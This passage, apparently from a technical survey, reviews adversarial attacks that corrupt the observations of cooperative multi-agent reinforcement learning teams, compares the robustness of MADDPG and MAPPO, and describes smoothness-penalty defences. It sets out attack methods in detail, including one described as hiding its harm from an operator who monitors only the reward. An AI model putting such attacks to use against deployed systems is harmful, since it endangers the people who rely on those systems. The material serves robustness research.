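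This attack has two weaknesses. First, a well-trained actor's output is usually close to the maximum of the critic's estimate, where the gradient is nearly zero and gives little guidance. Starting from a random perturbation helps here too. Second, the critic's estimate assumes that all agents will act on true observations from the next step onwards, so it underestimates the harm of a continuing attack. Lin and colleagues similarly object that QMIX's value network learns only from agents assumed to choose their best actions, so it predicts the team's reward poorly when one of them doesn't.

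Zhu and colleagues make more elaborate use of a critic in their MinMax attack on algorithms that limit a safety cost. They first choose actions for all the attacked agents jointly, so that the mistakes compound, and assume that the other agents will respond as helpfully as they can within a set range. Then they search for observations that make the attacked agents' policies output those actions. The attack raised safety costs more than earlier observation attacks did while largely preserving the task reward, so an operator who monitored only the reward could miss it.

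### Trained adversaries

Once the agents' weights are fixed, finding the worst perturbations is a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a perturbation as its action and receives the negative of the team's reward. Han and colleagues prove that an optimal attacker exists for any fixed team policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

A trained adversary can plan ahead, whereas the gradient attacks above choose each step's perturbation separately. For example, it can let an agent approach a landmark and mislead it only when a teammate is too far away to take over. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a learned adversary for single agents that did more damage than step-by-step optimization in simulated robot tasks. Training such an adversary takes a long time and requires access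 to the environment and its rewards.

In what they believed was the first study of attacks on cooperative teams, Lin and colleagues perturbed the observations of one agent in a QMIX team. They trained a policy to choose the action by that agent that would hurt the team most in the long run, then used a gradient attack to make the agent take it. Small perturbations could not induce some harmful actions, so they added a training penalty that steered the policy towards actions the gradient attack could induce. In StarCraft II, the attack lowered the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The changes to the agent's 96 readings, which range from −1 to 1, added up to 8.3 on average. The attack was almost as damaging as controlling the agent's actions directly.

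Han and colleagues pair each agent with an adversary network that receives the true state and directly outputs a change to every reading. They then limit these changes to the perturbation budget.

### Attacks with a learned model of the environment

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, attacked MADDPG in all their experiments. Their method, c-MBA, doesn't need a trained adversary. Instead, the attacker trains a network $f$ to predict the next state from the present state and the agents' actions, and chooses a failure state $s_{\text{fail}}$ in which the team does badly. At each step, the attack looks for perturbations that bring the predicted next state as close as possible to failure:

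$$\min_{\delta}\; d\big(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{\text{fail}}\big), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, \mu_1(o_1+\delta_1), \dots, \mu_N(o_N+\delta_N)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance, and $\delta_i$ is zero for agents the attacker does not target. The attacker needs the actors' weights to compute gradients through them, but does not need the critic.

For the simulated walking robots in four of the five environments, Pham and colleagues could define failure by hand, for example as a body height or forward speed of zero. They also had a method that requires no knowledge of the task. It finds the recorded step with the lowest reward and uses the state that step led to as the failure state. This method worked at least as well as the hand-made definitions.

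In one of these environments, four agents each control one leg of a robot. Pham and colleagues attacked one agent with a budget of 0.05. On average, c-MBA reduced team reward about nine times as much as uniform noise, six times as much as Gaussian noise and 1.7 times as much as a version of Lin and colleagues' attack adapted to continuous actions.

The attack did not need an accurate prediction network. The best network had an average squared error of 0.33 on test data. Another, trained for a single pass on a fifth of the data, had an error of 0.79, not far below the 1.24 of an untrained network, but the attack was about as strong with it as with the best one. This may be because the attacker needs only the direction in which an action moves the state, which can be roughly right even when the prediction is inaccurate.

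The results were weaker in the fifth environment, a particle task with three agents. c-MBA did only slightly more damage than noise when Pham and colleagues attacked two of the agents, but much more when they attacked all three. One explanation for the weaker results is that particle agents can usually recover from a bad push, unlike a walking robot that tips over. Another is that the attack looks only one step ahead, and a single push barely changes a particle agent's position in that time. Pham and colleagues don't test either explanation.

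### Choosing which agent to attack

An attacker who can corrupt the observations of only some agents has to choose which ones to target. In cooperative navigation, misleading the only agent near a landmark does more harm than misleading one whose landmark a teammate also covers. The most harmful choice of target can therefore change from step to step.

Pham and colleagues train a network that divides the perturbation among the agents, then attack the agents with the largest shares. In a test with six agents, each controlling one joint of a running robot, this lowered the team's reward by 33% more than attacking the best fixed choice of agents and by 80% more than choosing victims at random. Random choice often lowered the reward less than attacking the same well-chosen agent throughout.

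Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search jointly for the agents to attack and the actions that would hurt the team most. Their method keeps 400 candidates, each listing some agents and an action for each one. It repeatedly mixes candidates and keeps those with the lowest estimated team value. A gradient attack then finds observations that make the agents take the chosen actions. To estimate the value of a team that makes mistakes, they train a new network while the agents sometimes act at random, which avoids the problem Lin and colleagues found in QMIX's value network.

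They designed this method for QMIX and a simpler relative, VDN, both with discrete actions. *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to continuous actions, where MADDPG's policies are strictly deterministic. In tests on two algorithms in three environments, the extended attack disturbed the agents more than existing attacks did. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) perturbs the agents' actions as well as their observations.

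### Attacks without access to the networks

The gradient attacks and c-MBA require the actors' weights, which an attacker is unlikely to have for a deployed team unless someone steals them. Two recent studies do not assume this access.

Andam and colleagues' Misalign attack requires only the agents' observations. Agents in the same environment receive related readings, so a network can learn to predict one agent's observation from the others'. The attacker trains such a network, $f$, and then looks for the perturbations that make its predictions worst:

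$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) - (o_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $o_{-i}$ stands for the observations of all agents except $i$. The objective contains no actions or rewards. It makes the agents disagree about where things are, so that, for example, two StarCraft soldiers no longer attack the same weakened enemy.

Across the study's 22 tasks, the attack often did as much harm as one that imitates the victims' policies, which requires their actions as well as their observations. In two StarCraft battles, it did nearly as much harm as an attack with full access to the policies. The prediction network could be trained on observations from as few as 1,000 steps, which would be 40 episodes of cooperative navigation.

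The main experiments used MAPPO teams, and some tests used QMIX. The attack worked better when agents could observe more of their surroundings, because their observations then overlapped more. In cooperative navigation, all agents observe the same landmarks and one another, so one agent's observation nearly determines another's. MADDPG teams may therefore be vulnerable to the attack, but Andam and colleagues did not test any.

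*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents AdapAM, a method that uses both observations and actions. It first trains proxy agents to imitate the team. At each step, a second policy selects one victim and one harmful action, and a gradient attack on the victim's proxy finds a small perturbation that should produce that action. The real victim usually responds the same way because the proxy resembles it.

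Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting, which describes the attack itself but not the training of the selecting policy. During that training, the attacker has to run the team in its environment, observe the true state and receive the team's reward.

AdapAM attacked QMIX teams in eight tasks, two of which were particle tasks. In `spread`, the cooperative navigation task, it lowered the reward from −547 to −1,059. Random perturbations on all agents lowered it to −1,057, but their largest change to a reading was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for AdapAM. The reward of teams trained against a range of attackers with a method called ROMANCE fell nearly as far, from −596 to −1,024. AdapAM was harder to detect than the other attacks, although a detector for unusual actions still caught many cases.

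### What corrupted observations cost MADDPG teams

The clearest figures for MADDPG itself come from Han and colleagues. They tested it on four particle tasks with true observations, with random noise and with a trained adversary. They also tested MAPPO, a variant of MADDPG called M3DDPG and their own algorithm, RMA3C. Each figure is the mean reward per episode over 2,000 episodes and 10 runs, and higher is better:

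| Task | True observations | Random noise | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −388.59 ± 60.72 | −487.67 ± 72.28 | −537.56 ± 72.28 |
| Exchange target | −45.79 ± 23.50 | −55.79 ± 26.78 | −71.65 ± 42.50 |
| Keep-away | −8.80 ± 5.07 | −11.21 ± 6.82 | −14.72 ± 5.44 |
| Physical deception | 3.03 ± 0.67 | 1.24 ± 0.47 | −0.95 ± 1.32 |

The adversary reduced the team's reward by about 1.5 times as much as noise did in cooperative navigation, and by 2.2 to 2.6 times as much in the other three tasks. However, the noise used only part of its budget.

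The smaller losses could be due to chance, depending on what the ± figures measure. If they measure the spread between episodes, chance is unlikely to explain any of the losses, because there were 2,000 episodes. If they measure the spread between the 10 runs, chance could explain the effect of noise in exchange target and keep-away. The two perturbed results for cooperative navigation have the same ± figure, 72.28, which may be a copying error.

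The perturbed columns of the table appear to come from agents that also trained on perturbed observations, while the first column comes from agents that trained on true ones. So the table doesn't show what happens when someone corrupts the observations of a MADDPG team that trained on true ones. Han and colleagues write that they used the perturbations both to train and to test the other algorithms, and their appendix reports training results under the same labels as the test results. The test scores are slightly better than the scores at the end of training under the same perturbation, as one would expect if these are the same agents without exploration noise.

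Training on false observations can prepare agents for them or damage what the agents learn, so ordinary MADDPG agents might do worse or better than the table suggests. Testing them with and without perturbations would show which.

Han and colleagues trained the adversary against RMA3C's agents, then used the saved adversary on the other algorithms, including MADDPG. They give the length of this training as 100,000 episodes in the text and 10,000 in the list of settings. An adversary trained against the MADDPG agents themselves would probably find more of their weaknesses, so −537.56 is unlikely to be the worst possible score even at this budget.

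The budget of 1.0 was 20 times the 0.05 that Pham and colleagues used on their walking robots and nearly eight times the largest change AdapAM made in `spread`. The table therefore provides little information about small errors.

The adversary's aim of minimizing the team's return is well defined only when all agents share one reward. In keep-away and physical deception, the agents have opposing interests, and Han and colleagues leave the theory of that case to future work.

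### A teammate that misleads by moving

Reward totals don't show what the agents did wrong. *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon et al., 2022) describes the mistakes in a related experiment. The researchers took control of one agent in a MADDPG team but didn't corrupt any observations, so the other agents accurately observed a teammate that was behaving strangely.

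Corrupting one agent's sensors affects its teammates much as direct control of that agent would, because in both cases they receive true observations of an agent that behaves strangely. False observations can produce only the actions that the agent's actor would choose for some observation within the budget, while direct control allows any action. The worst harm possible through direct control is therefore an upper limit on the harm from corrupting one agent's observations. Lin and colleagues' result for QMIX suggests that an observation attack can come close to this limit.

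Liu and colleagues tried four ways of controlling the agent:

- The randomly timed attack replaces its actions with random ones at a given share of steps.
- The strategically timed attack intervenes when the agent strongly prefers one action over the others, on the assumption that this action matters most.
- The counterfactual attack chooses actions that should change the teammates' behaviour as much as possible.
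- The zero-sum attack trains a policy to minimize the team's reward.

In cooperative navigation, they counted the landmarks that the team occupied, out of three. These are the averages when the attacker had access to the policies and the reward:

| Attack | No steps attacked | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.611 | 1.311 | 0.958 | 0.695 | 0.502 |
| Strategically timed | 1.611 | 1.308 | 0.955 | 0.711 | 0.562 |
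| Counterfactual | 1.611 | 1.007 | 0.786 | 0.601 | 0.489 |
| Zero-sum | 1.611 | 1.102 | 0.868 | 0.722 | 0.573 |

When the attacker had full control, the team occupied only about half a landmark on average. Attackers who had no access to the policies and had to learn imitations of them did nearly as well, limiting the team to between 0.502 and 0.688 landmarks.

If the three agents contributed equally and the attack removed only the compromised agent's share, the other two would still occupy two thirds of 1.611, or about 1.07 landmarks. In the strongest attacks, the team occupied less than half that many, which suggests that the two healthy agents also did much worse than usual.

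But the 1.07 is a rough guide. Two agents on one landmark count only once, so a team that loses one agent might keep more or less than two thirds of its landmarks. The compromised agent can also bump its teammates off their landmarks, which harms them without misleading them. A better comparison would be a team whose third agent stands still or is absent, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. They also don't give error margins for their averages.

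The random attack did about as much damage as the planned ones when it controlled the agent at every step. Planning mattered more at 25% of steps, where the counterfactual attack left 1.007 landmarks occupied and the random attack left 1.311. Under full control, the damage may come mainly from the other agents losing a competent teammate and facing unfamiliar behaviour, whether that behaviour is random or planned.

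The zero-sum result also helps explain a failure in Pham and colleagues' experiments. They trained a similar policy to adapt Lin and colleagues' attack to their particle task, but it couldn't lower the team's reward effectively. The same approach worked for Liu and colleagues on MADDPG in cooperative navigation, so the policy probably failed because of how it was trained rather than because the team was resistant to the attack.

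In physical deception, Liu and colleagues measured how far the nearest agent was from the target landmark. The distance rose from 0.163 to between 0.356 and 0.688 under full control, depending on the attack and the attacker's knowledge. The strategically timed attack was the most damaging here, cutting the team's reward by about 86%, compared with 33% in cooperative navigation.

### Two agents on one landmark

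In some of the episodes that Liu and colleagues replayed, the compromised agent moved to a landmark that a teammate already covered. Its own landmark stayed empty, and the teammate didn't leave to cover it.

Corrupted observations can produce the same result without anyone taking control of an agent. Suppose a free landmark is 0.6 away from an agent and a landmark that a teammate covers is 1.0 away in the opposite direction. If the attacker adds 0.3 to the first distance and subtracts 0.3 from the second, the covered landmark appears nearer, at 0.7 against 0.9. A budget of ε can reverse the order of two such distances if they differ by less than 2ε. Han and colleagues' budget of 1.0 is therefore enough for almost any pair of landmarks in the starting area, while a budget of 0.1 works only when the distances differ by less than 0.2.

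The agent's actor may also use its teammates' positions to decide which landmark to cover. If so, the attacker can shift a teammate's apparent position instead of a landmark's, so that the landmark the teammate is covering looks free.

### An agent that stalls between two landmarks

In the counterfactual attack, the compromised agent sometimes left its landmark just before a teammate arrived at another one. The teammate, whose observations were all accurate, then stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

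This kind of stall is possible because MADDPG's actors have no memory and always give the same action for the same observation. If an agent is at rest, its actor outputs no push, and nothing else on the map moves, then the next observation and action will be the same as the last. During training, exploration noise would soon have moved the agent, so the actor had little need to learn how to leave such a spot. After training, there is no such noise. Liu and colleagues report the stall but don't test its cause.

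An attacker who corrupts observations can bring about the same failure more actively, by turning the agent back each time it crosses the midpoint.

### A deception that gives itself away

In the physical deception task, the two agents normally split up and cover both landmarks so that the rival can't tell which one is the target. In Liu and colleagues' replays, the compromised agent left the decoy landmark while its teammate stayed at the target. The target was then the only landmark with an agent on it, which led the rival to it in one episode.

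Liu and colleagues regard the teammate's failure to react as a lack of robustness in MADDPG, and argue that an agent shouldn't have to rely on a teammate that isn't doing its job. But it is less clear what the teammate should have done, because if it had left the target to hide the clue, no agent would have been there to earn the reward.

False observations could break the deception in the same way. For example, if the decoy landmark appeared to be somewhere else, the agent assigned to it would wait beside an empty spot. In Han and colleagues' experiments, rewards for this task fell from 3.03 to −0.95 under the trained adversary, but we can't tell from the totals how often the deception failed this way.

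The rival doesn't always benefit. In other replays, the compromised agent left the decoy uncovered and moved towards the target, but the rival stood still instead of following. The rival was also a MADDPG agent, and the strange behaviour was as unfamiliar to it as to the others. Tests against such a rival can therefore make the deception look safer than it would be against an opponent that can use the clue.

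## Whether MADDPG is more fragile than methods with stochastic policies

MADDPG's policies are deterministic when actions are continuous, so an attacker who has a copy of the actor can predict exactly what each false observation will make the agent do. The attacker can only shift the probabilities of different actions when the policy is stochastic, as in MAPPO. This suggests that MADDPG teams are more fragile, but two studies that tested both algorithms reached opposite results.

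### The case that determinism is a weakness

Zhang and colleagues prove that under attack, a stochastic policy can sometimes achieve results that no deterministic policy can match in every state. Han and colleagues use a small game to extend the proof to teams. Two agents each choose between two actions. In state 1 they earn a reward of 1 if their actions match, and in state 2 they earn it if their actions differ. They move to the other state if their actions match, and otherwise they stay. The attacker can make either state look like the other.

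With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at every step is worth 100. Agents who match in state 1 and differ in state 2 get all of it when nobody interferes. These are the values under the worst attack:

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match in one state, differ in the other | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

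No deterministic policy is worth at least 50 from both states, which proves the theorem. But the policy of always matching is worth only 0.25 less than 50 from state 2, and it is worth 0.25 more than 50 from state 1. If both starting states are equally likely, the last three policies are all worth 50 on average. No memoryless policy can do better, because the attacker can always show the agents state 1. So randomness can help in principle, but it helps very little in this game.

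Randomness can also help when there is no attacker. If several situations produce the same observation, a deterministic agent without memory has to take the same action in all of them. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a toy example with three states that the agent can't tell apart. The best fixed policy chooses one of two actions with a probability of about 0.39, and does better than always choosing the same action. The MADDPG agent that stalled between two empty landmarks may have had a similar problem, since an occasional random push would have got it moving again.

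A third argument is that MAPPO's training objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, while MADDPG's does not. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained single PPO agents to control chaotic systems, with ten agents for each of five entropy settings. When they added Gaussian noise to the observations, agents trained with the bonus were more robust. They link this to smoother, less complex networks. If they are right, the benefit comes from how the network was trained, so it could remain even if the agent stopped sampling its actions. They didn't test teams of agents or adversarial attacks.

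### Why sampling may not help

A stochastic policy is also a neural network, and its probabilities can change as sharply as a deterministic actor's output. The agent between two landmarks, for example, pushed right at 0.46 on its true observation and left at 0.91 under attack. A stochastic agent could use the same network to choose between a full push right and a full push left. It would push right 73% of the time on the true observation and about 5% of the time under attack. Its average push would be the same as the deterministic agent's, 0.46 before the attack and −0.91 during it.

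Sampling can also cost reward, because random variation around the best action adds to the average loss.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* points out that ordinary PPO training doesn't limit how sharply the action probabilities change with the observation. In that study, 95.8% of the agents in an ordinary PPO team reached their goals with true observations. Across 21 tests with corrupted observations, the average was 73.3% and the worst result was 2.5%. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.20 and five random starts, 72.5% still reached their goals.

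However, these agents always took their most probable action after training, so the result shows that a network trained as a stochastic policy can be fragile, but not whether sampling actions would have protected it.

### A large study that favours MAPPO on observations

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Simin Li and colleagues compare MADDPG with MAPPO and HAPPO, a related method designed for teams whose agents have different roles. They used 18 simulated tasks:

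| Environment | Tasks | Steps per episode | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands | 6 | About 80 | Two robot hands catch, stack and turn objects |
| Quadrotors | 6 | About 1,600 | Small drones fly to their goals without colliding |
| Traffic | 3 | About 1,000 | Agents control traffic lights or the speed of vehicles in a line |
| Voltage control | 3 | About 200 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters keep a power grid's voltage within limits |

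Actions are continuous everywhere except in traffic, so MADDPG's policies were strictly deterministic in 15 of the 18 tasks.

All teams trained without disturbances. Li and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested the teams under 13 kinds of disturbance. Six corrupted the observations with Gaussian noise, a gradient attack or a trained adversary, each applied either to all agents with a budget of 0.1 or to one agent with a budget of 0.2. Another six disturbed the agents' actions in corresponding ways. The last changed features of the environment, such as the size of obstacles.

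They measured robustness and resilience for each disturbance. Robustness is the return while the disturbance continues. Resilience, or recovery, is the return when a new, undisturbed episode starts in the state that the disturbance led to. Including one test without any disturbance, that makes 27 tests per trained team. The study's total of 82,620 experiments therefore corresponds to 3,060 trained teams (18 tasks × 34 variants of the training settings × 5 random seeds). This calculation has no factor for the three algorithms, so it isn't clear how the 34 variants are divided among them.

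The algorithms didn't differ significantly in overall robustness or recovery. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with corrupted observations. The paper's text doesn't give the size of these differences.

Li and colleagues' explanation for the first difference is plausible. MADDPG adds noise to its actions throughout training, whereas MAPPO and HAPPO policies become more deterministic as they converge, so their agents get less practice with wrong actions late in training. Their explanation for the second difference is weaker, because they attribute it to MAPPO and HAPPO's centralised critic, and MADDPG has one too.

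The gradient attack may also have been stronger against some algorithms than others. It searches for the observation that most changes the policy's probability distribution over actions. A deterministic policy has no spread of probabilities to compare, so an attack on MADDPG needs a different measure of change, such as the distance between two actions.

### A smaller study with the opposite result

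Han and colleagues tested MAPPO on the two fully cooperative particle tasks, under the same conditions as MADDPG. These are its mean rewards per episode:

| Task | True observations | Random noise | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −381.70 ± 54.06 | −523.83 ± 78.45 | −572.39 ± 79.34 |
| Exchange target | −37.62 ± 18.94 | −86.51 ± 30.86 | −109.26 ± 47.97 |

MAPPO scored slightly better than MADDPG on true observations and worse on corrupted ones. In cooperative navigation, the trained adversary lowered MAPPO's score by 191 points and MADDPG's by 149. In exchange target, it lowered MAPPO's score by 72 points and MADDPG's by 26, while random noise lowered MAPPO's by 49 and MADDPG's by 10.

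With six agents in cooperative navigation, the order reversed. Under the trained adversary, MAPPO scored −3,121.90 and MADDPG −3,405.27. Han and colleagues don't give scores on true observations for this version, so the attack may have lowered MAPPO's score less, or MAPPO may have been better at the task even without the attack.

### What could explain the disagreement

The most important difference is probably in the training. Li and colleagues trained their teams on true observations, while Han and colleagues appear to have trained their MADDPG and MAPPO teams on perturbed ones. Li and colleagues' study therefore measures how well trained policies withstand false observations, while Han and colleagues' study also measures how well each algorithm learns from them.

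MADDPG may have an advantage in that kind of learning. It reuses stored steps many times, and each update averages over a batch of 1,024, which smooths out some of the noise. MAPPO learns from its most recent episodes and then discards them. Both trained for only 10,000 episodes, or 250,000 steps, so MAPPO had less opportunity to average out the errors.

The budgets also differ, at 1.0 in Han and colleagues' study and 0.1 or 0.2 in the larger one. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the range of a reading depends on the task, but policies that withstand small errors may not withstand much larger ones.

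Tuning could also matter. Han and colleagues gave MAPPO one hidden layer, a learning rate of 0.0007 and a discount factor of 0.99. MADDPG had two hidden layers, a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95. MAPPO's good scores on true observations suggest that its settings suited the ordinary task, but they may have worked less well for training on false observations.

Some of the differences could also be due to chance. If the ± figures measure the spread between the 10 runs, the 35-point gap between MAPPO's and MADDPG's scores under the adversary in cooperative navigation is only about one standard error. The gaps in exchange target are about two standard errors, which is stronger evidence but not conclusive.

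Neither comparison isolates the effect of determinism, because MADDPG and MAPPO also differ in how they explore, store data and update their actors. A better test would be to train both on true observations in the same tasks and attack each with its own adversary at several budgets. Testing the same MAPPO team with sampled actions and then with its most probable ones would show how much the randomness itself affects robustness.

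For now, the larger study is better evidence about MADDPG teams that train in an accurate simulator and later receive false observations, because it tested that situation on more varied tasks. But it doesn't show that determinism causes the difference, and its result may not hold for large errors or for the particle tasks.

### Robustness to one disturbance may not carry over to another

A team can withstand a disturbance but recover poorly from it, or recover well after failing to withstand it. Li and colleagues describe two quadrotors with separate goals. While a gradient attack altered their observations, the quadrotors got close to their goals but couldn't hold their positions. After the attack, they reached the goals normally.

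In another task, with more and larger obstacles than in training, the quadrotors still reached their shared goal with minor collisions. They did worse when the extra obstacles were removed and they started from the state this disturbance had left them in. They were unusually close to the goal, and one accelerated too quickly and overshot it. (The labels "robust" and "resilient" are swapped for these two cases in the paper's appendix, but the descriptions are clear.) It's unclear from the description which algorithm controlled the quadrotors.

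Across the whole study, robustness results correlated less between disturbance types (observation, action and environment) than within each type. A team that copes with action noise may therefore still fail when its observations are false. Robustness to small errors on all agents also poorly predicted robustness to a larger error on one agent.

Li and colleagues call these kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", which is too strong, because their tests only show that some correlations are lower than others. The tests may also overstate the certainty, because they may have counted each pair of disturbances twice. The figures reported for the three types imply 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs. The evidence on one agent versus all agents is weaker, because the result for robustness only just passes the usual threshold for significance.

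Good performance without disturbances predicted robustness to mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more harmful. A MADDPG team's score on true observations is therefore a poor guide to its performance under a strong attack.

### How training settings change the result

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting mattered more than changing the algorithm. A comparison between MADDPG and MAPPO can therefore depend heavily on how the experimenters configured them. The MADDPG in this study was quite different from the 2017 version. Its replay buffer held 5,000 entries instead of a million, and its critic learned from 20-step targets instead of one-step targets.

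A 20-step target adds up 20 real rewards, then uses the critic's estimate for the rest. Li and colleagues also tried 5 and 25 steps, but neither had a statistically significant effect on robustness in a regression that estimated each setting's contribution in combination with others.

The effect of MADDPG's exploration noise, which they varied from 0.001 to 1, also depended on the task. They recommend a moderate amount, because a lot of noise can push a good policy into bad situations. In the regression, the lowest noise level was associated with significantly worse recovery, possibly because those agents had little practice correcting mistakes. For MAPPO and HAPPO, more exploration generally improved robustness and recovery. This supports the argument for an entropy bonus, although the results are averaged over disturbances to actions and the environment as well as to observations.

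The findings on other settings combine the algorithms, so they are less certain for MADDPG alone:

- **Critic learning rate.** A critic that learned faster than the actor improved undisturbed performance, robustness and recovery. This makes sense for MADDPG, whose actor learns only through the critic's gradient and so benefits from a critic that has caught up with the current policy.
- **Activation function.** Leaky ReLU did better than the ordinary rectified linear units that Lowe and colleagues used. An ordinary unit can stay inactive throughout training and then switch on when a false observation arrives. A leaky unit keeps a small slope for negative inputs, so it continues to learn. In the regression, though, Leaky ReLU added no clear robustness to the other improvements.
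- **Parameter sharing.** Giving all agents the same network usually reduced robustness, since they then share the same weaknesses. It helped in traffic, where the agents have similar roles.
- **Early stopping.** Saving the best version of a team from any point in training, instead of the last one, improved robustness by 13.62% on average and undisturbed performance by 2.85%. But "best" meant the highest combined score for performance, robustness and recovery, so some improvement was guaranteed. Testing the saved teams on new disturbances would show how much of it is real.

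Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 34.78% on average across the algorithms. This figure may be too high because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they were trying to improve.

Recurrent networks, which give agents a memory of earlier observations, had no consistent advantage. In the regression, they improved robustness but reduced performance without disturbances. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent under attack could get more reward with memory than with any memoryless policy, because it can detect patterns in the false observations.

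Memory doesn't help against every attacker. In Han and colleagues' two-state game, if the attacker always shows state 1, the agents learn nothing from their observations, however many they remember. Memory could also prolong the harm, because false readings may keep affecting an agent's actions after its sensors are working again. Li and colleagues' recovery test would probably miss this because it starts a new episode, at which point their code clears the network's memory.

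## Training actors to act alike on clean and perturbed observations

An attacker gains little by perturbing observations if the actor gives nearly the same action for every observation within the perturbation budget. Designers can encourage this consistency by adding a smoothness penalty to the actor's loss or by training the actor on perturbed observations.

### How much value an attack can take

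The penalty has its origin in a theorem that Zhang and colleagues proved for a single agent. It uses the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two probability distributions over actions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}$$

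Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ with true observations, and $\tilde{V}_\pi(s)$ is the return under the worst attack. $B(s)$ contains the observations that the attacker may show instead of $s$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. The proof treats the attacked agent as an unattacked one with a slightly different policy, then applies an existing result on how much the returns of two policies can differ when they choose similar actions.

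The bound is loose. With Lowe and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, α is 762 times $R_{\max}$. Rewards in cooperative navigation are never positive, so no attack can lower the return by more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.026 for every perturbation within the budget. It is mainly useful for identifying this distance as something training can reduce.

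Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, prove a similar bound and note that it also covers cooperative teams if one treats the joint action as a single agent's action. However, the distance between two joint action distributions can be nearly as large as the sum of the agents' separate distances, so the bound loosens as the attacker corrupts more agents' observations.

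### Why a deterministic policy needs noise

The bound is uninformative for a deterministic policy with continuous actions, because any change in the action gives the maximum distance of 1. By this measure, pushes of 0.46 and 0.47 are as far apart as pushes of 0.46 and −0.91.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the action. The two distributions then overlap, and for small changes the distance between them is

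$$D_{TV} \approx \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad d = \|\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\|_2$$

(The paper gives twice this value because its proof omits a factor of one half from the definition of the distance. This makes no practical difference, since designers tune the weight of the penalty.) A smaller $d$ means a smaller bound, and $d$ is easy to compute because it is the distance between two outputs of the actor.

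The guarantee is still weak. With σ = 0.1, the bound for cooperative navigation is informative only if no perturbation within the budget changes the action by more than about 0.007. More noise would loosen this limit but make the agents' movements less precise. The theorem also covers only the noisy policy, while MADDPG agents normally act without noise after training.

### One update with the penalty

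With the penalty, the loss that MADDPG minimizes for actor $i$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-Q_i\big(x, a_1, \dots, \mu_i(o_i), \dots, a_N\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\mu_i(o_i + \delta_i) - \mu_i(o_i)\big\|_2\Big]$$

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the critic's estimate. The critic still receives true observations and trains as before. An actor update then has three steps:

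1. Draw a batch of stored steps from the replay buffer.
2. For each observation in the batch, search for the perturbation that changes the actor's output most. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues take five gradient steps and add noise to each, so that the search can leave its starting point.
3. Hold these perturbations fixed and change the actor's weights to lower the whole loss.

(The algorithm printed in their paper adds the penalty's gradient to the one that raises the critic's estimate. It should subtract it, because adding it would make the actor more sensitive.)

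The two terms can conflict, as they do for the agent between two landmarks. Its actor outputs $\tanh(k(d_2 - d_1))$, with $k = 10$. On the true distances the output is 0.46, and the search finds the perturbation that changes it to −0.91, so the penalty is 1.37λ. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by $g$ for each unit of push to the right. For a small increase in $k$, the critic's term improves by $0.039g$ per unit of $k$, and the penalty grows by $0.066\lambda$ per unit. The update therefore lowers $k$, making the actor less steep, if λ is larger than about $0.6g$, and raises $k$ if λ is smaller.

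Because $g$ depends on the scale of the rewards, a weight that suits one task may be useless in another. Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 3 in two small tasks and from 30 to 1,000 in three larger ones.

The penalty also shrinks the untrained weights on the four unused message inputs in cooperative navigation, because the search perturbs these inputs too. This removes a weakness of ordinary MADDPG without reducing performance.

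Each search step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the actor, but the networks are small, and much of the training time goes into simulation and the critics. Bukharin and colleagues measured 1.83 seconds for 50 episodes of cooperative navigation with the penalty and 1.13 seconds with ordinary MADDPG.

A gradient search can miss the worst perturbation, and training then doesn't penalize the actor's sensitivity to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the search with a calculated upper bound on the change in the action. Calculating the bound takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network, but lowering it is certain to limit the worst change at the observations in the batch.

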